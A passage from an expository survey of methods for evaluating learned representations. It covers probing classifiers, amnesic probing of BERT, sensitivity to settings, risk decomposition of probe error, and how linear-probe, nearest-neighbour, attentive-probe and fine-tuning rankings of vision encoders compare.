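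Voita and Titov conclude that description length needs no search for probe settings, but the ten settings they tested varied the number and size of the hidden layers, not the scale of the features or the penalty. A probe with a poor learning rate for one encoder's features will learn slowly from every block and produce a long code. A fixed $C$ is also a problem because it penalises the weights far more heavily in the early, small blocks. An analyst comparing encoders this way should still standardise the features and choose $C$ for each block, using only the labels already sent.

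### Information that the model does not use

A high probe score doesn't show that the model uses the property the probe found, which matters to researchers who probe a model to learn how it works. The model and the probe are trained separately, so the score shows only a correlation between embedding and label. Belinkov regards this as a main limitation of probing.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing a property from BERT's embeddings and watching how well BERT still predicted words. They train a linear probe for the property and delete the direction it uses. For a probe with a single weight vector, that means replacing each embedding by

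$$x' = x-\frac{w^\top x}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w .$$

"Amnesic Probing" tests whether BERT relies on a property by training a linear probe to predict it, deleting the probe's direction from the representations, and repeating with a new probe on what is left. If BERT does rely on the property, its predictions should get worse. Probe accuracy did not correlate with how much they worsened, so a property that is easy to decode may matter little to the model.

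Other experiments are more favourable to probes. Belinkov describes work by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on tests of subject-verb agreement, so in that case the probe had found information the model used. A small drop in performance after deleting linear directions is ambiguous, because the model may still use a nonlinear trace of the property that the linear probes missed.

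The objection matters less for most of the comparisons in the earlier sections. A hospital that fits a classifier to frozen ECG embeddings uses the information itself, so it doesn't matter whether the encoder needed that information to fill in masked heartbeats. The objection applies when someone infers how the encoder works from a probe score.

### Should a good encoder tolerate any settings?

Lee and colleagues claim that a generic representation should be insensitive to evaluation settings. If an encoder does well only after a long search for the right learning rate, its features are less useful to someone with a new task and little time. On this view, sensitivity is a defect of the encoder that tuning hides.

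But sensitivity can come simply from the scale of the features. In Lee and colleagues' own experiments, a normalisation layer removed nearly all the differences between recipes, which would be unlikely if the features were deeply flawed. They recommend the layer as standard practice.

Their fine-tuning results are stronger evidence. They fine-tuned whole networks on photographs of cars under three recipes. DeiT, pretrained with labels, scored between 80% and 89%. DINO scored 92% under its own recipe and 11% and 9% under the other two. They traced this sensitivity to the weight decay used in pretraining, which had little effect on linear-probe or nearest-neighbour scores. Here the encoders did differ in a way that matters to users, and a well-tuned probe would not have shown it.

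One reason to compare each encoder at its best setting is that the best settings can differ widely. In the satellite-image study by Lehmann and colleagues, the median best $C$ was about 0.006 for one encoder and 2.5 for another, a factor of 400, so no fixed value suits both. Accuracy varied by 12 to 38 points over a wide grid of $C$ values. A user who can run a sweep in seconds also has little reason to care how an encoder performs at a bad value.

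Once the features are standardised, it makes sense to measure both what a linear probe can extract and how carefully $C$ must be tuned to extract it. An analyst can report the tuned score to measure extraction, and the range of $C$ that comes within, say, one point of that score to measure sensitivity to tuning. An untuned score on raw features mixes these two quantities with the effect of arbitrary feature units.

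### Splitting the error into four parts

In *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023) separate linear extractability from ease by using four ImageNet error rates to measure where a probe's errors come from. The percentages here are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Symbol | Error rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | A network of the same architecture trained with labels, on its training images | 1% |
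| $b$ | A linear probe on the images that trained it | 15% |
| $c$ | A linear probe on images that the encoder saw in pretraining but the probe did not | 24% |
| $d$ | A linear probe on images new to both | 26% |

The usual test error $d$ then splits into

$$d = a+(b-a)+(c-b)+(d-c).$$

The first part, 1 point in the example, is *approximation error*, which comes from an architecture too limited for the task. The second, 14 points, is *usability error*, which arises because the linear probe can't separate the classes as well as the network trained with labels, even on the probe's own training images. The third, 9 points, is *probe generalisation error*, which comes from a limited number of labels. The last, 2 points, is *encoder generalisation error*, which comes from pretraining on a limited number of images. Estimating these four errors doesn't require pretraining another encoder.

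Dubois and colleagues applied the method to 169 encoders. For the best models, usability error was once the largest part of the total error, but it fell steadily between 2016 and 2019, and probe generalisation error has since become the largest. Reducing one tends to increase the other. An encoder that gives every image the same embedding has no generalisation error but is useless. If an encoder instead gives every training image its own feature, the probe can fit the training labels perfectly but learns nothing that applies to new images.

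The ranking of encoders can change with the number of labels used to train the probe. With all the ImageNet labels, a wide ResNet-50 trained with SwAV, which learns by clustering images, beat a large vision transformer trained with MSN by 76% to 74% accuracy. With three labelled images per class, MSN won by 63% to 37%. Dubois and colleagues grouped the encoders into five categories by architecture and pretraining data, and in every category the best encoder with all the labels was different from the best with three per class.

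| Encoder | All labels | 1% of labels | Three per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV, wide ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 36.9% |
| MSN, small transformer | 76.1% | 67.5% | 60.4% |
| Mugs, small transformer, 1,536 features | 77.3% | 62.9% | 49.6% |
| Mugs, same network, 384 features | 77.0% | 66.6% | 57.9% |

The two Mugs rows come from the same network. Using a quarter as many features lowers the score by 0.3 points with all the labels but raises it by 8.3 points with three labels per class. So the number of layers fed to the probe can be enough to move an encoder up or down a few-label ranking.

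The estimates depend on the probe. A weaker penalty lowers the training error $b$ and usually widens the gap $c-b$, which shifts error from usability to generalisation without any change in the encoder. The split is unreliable on small datasets, where a lightly penalised probe can fit the training labels perfectly with almost any encoder and so shows no usability error. Dubois and colleagues also note that the probe's training data must be part of the encoder's pretraining data, which rules out most tests on new kinds of data. They pretrained only 14 of the 169 encoders themselves, so comparisons between training methods may reflect which models other people chose to publish.

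### Nearest neighbours, attention and fine-tuning

Other evaluation methods can rank encoders differently from a linear probe. Lehmann and colleagues ranked 100 encoders on six classification datasets, once with a linear probe and once with a vote among the five nearest neighbours. Linear-probe scores were 15.3 points higher on average. The Kendall correlation between the rankings was 0.60, so the two methods ordered about one pair of encoders in five differently. Panopticon, an encoder for satellite images, had an average rank of 5.9 with nearest neighbours and 13.1 with the linear probe. A large version of SwinV2, a general image network, improved from 32.8 with nearest neighbours to 15.8 with the linear probe. The rankings agreed more at the top, where seven encoders were in both top tens.

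Marks and colleagues found much closer agreement. For their 26 encoders on ImageNet, the Spearman correlation between nearest-neighbour and linear-probe rankings was 0.99 with normalised features. A Kendall correlation of 0.60 usually corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.8, so the choice of statistic doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies. Normalisation may be part of the reason, because a linear probe can learn to ignore large, uninformative features but nearest neighbours can't. Lehmann and colleagues also tuned the linear probe over 40 values of $C$ but used a fixed number of neighbours. All 26 of Marks and colleagues' encoders had been pretrained on ImageNet, while many of Lehmann and colleagues' 100 were tested on images unlike those they had been trained on.

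The score also depends on how the encoder's output becomes a single embedding. A vision transformer produces one vector per image patch, plus a "class token" meant to summarise the image. In Lehmann and colleagues' study, the class token scored 4.4 points higher than the average of the patch vectors with a nearest-neighbour classifier, but 0.6 points lower with a linear probe.

*Attentive probes* learn how much weight to give each patch. The simplest kind has one extra weight vector $u$. It computes a score $u^\top x_j$ for each patch $x_j$, converts the scores into positive weights $\alpha_j$ that add up to 1, and passes the weighted average $\sum_j \alpha_j x_j$ to a linear classifier. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares many versions and proposes one with several such vectors, 32 by default. The table gives ImageNet accuracies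 for MAE and DINO with vision transformers of the same size. The fine-tuning scores come from the original papers, whose training set-ups differed.

| Evaluation | MAE | DINO | DINO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 46.1% | 76.1% | 30.0 |
| Linear probe | 67.7% | 77.3% | 9.6 |
| Attentive probe | 75.6% | 77.8% | 2.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.6% | 82.8% | −0.8 |

DINO's training pushes the model to gather information about an image into one vector, whereas MAE's reconstruction task does not. DINO's lead over MAE shrinks as the evaluation allows more rearrangement of the features. This is consistent with Dubois and colleagues' decomposition, in which encoders trained by reconstruction have high usability error.

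For MAE, a plain average of the patches gave 66.7%, and adding a single 768-parameter vector to weight them gave about 72%. The linear classifier alone has about 768,000 weights, so the vector adds very little capacity. This is evidence against the concern, familiar from the debate over control tasks, that the attentive probe learns the task itself. Averaging had diluted information that was already in the patches.

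The paper also reports that attentive probing changes the order of methods. MAE passes BYOL (75.6% against 75.1%), and CAPI, another encoder that learns from masked images, passes CLIP (83.6% against 83.4%). These margins are narrow, and MAE and BYOL have different architectures, so the shrinking gap between MAE and DINO is better evidence that the probe matters. In language research, Belinkov notes a few studies in which more complex probes scored higher but the ranking of representations was much the same as with simple probes.

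A frozen encoder's score is also an imperfect predictor of its performance after fine-tuning. Lehmann and colleagues compared ten encoders on segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. The ranking with frozen encoders had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with the ranking after light adaptation, which trained only small added components, and 0.69 with the ranking after full fine-tuning. These correlations correspond to four and seven reversed pairs of encoders out of 45.

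Marks and colleagues tested which ImageNet score best predicts how encoders will rank on other datasets. The linear-probe score was the best predictor when averaged over datasets and ways of using the encoder, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85, just ahead of nearest neighbours at 0.84. The score from fine-tuning on a small share of the ImageNet labels best predicted how encoders ranked when fine-tuned on the new dataset. They used one fixed recipe per method for all 26 encoders, so some of the disagreement between methods may come from recipes that suited some encoders better than others.
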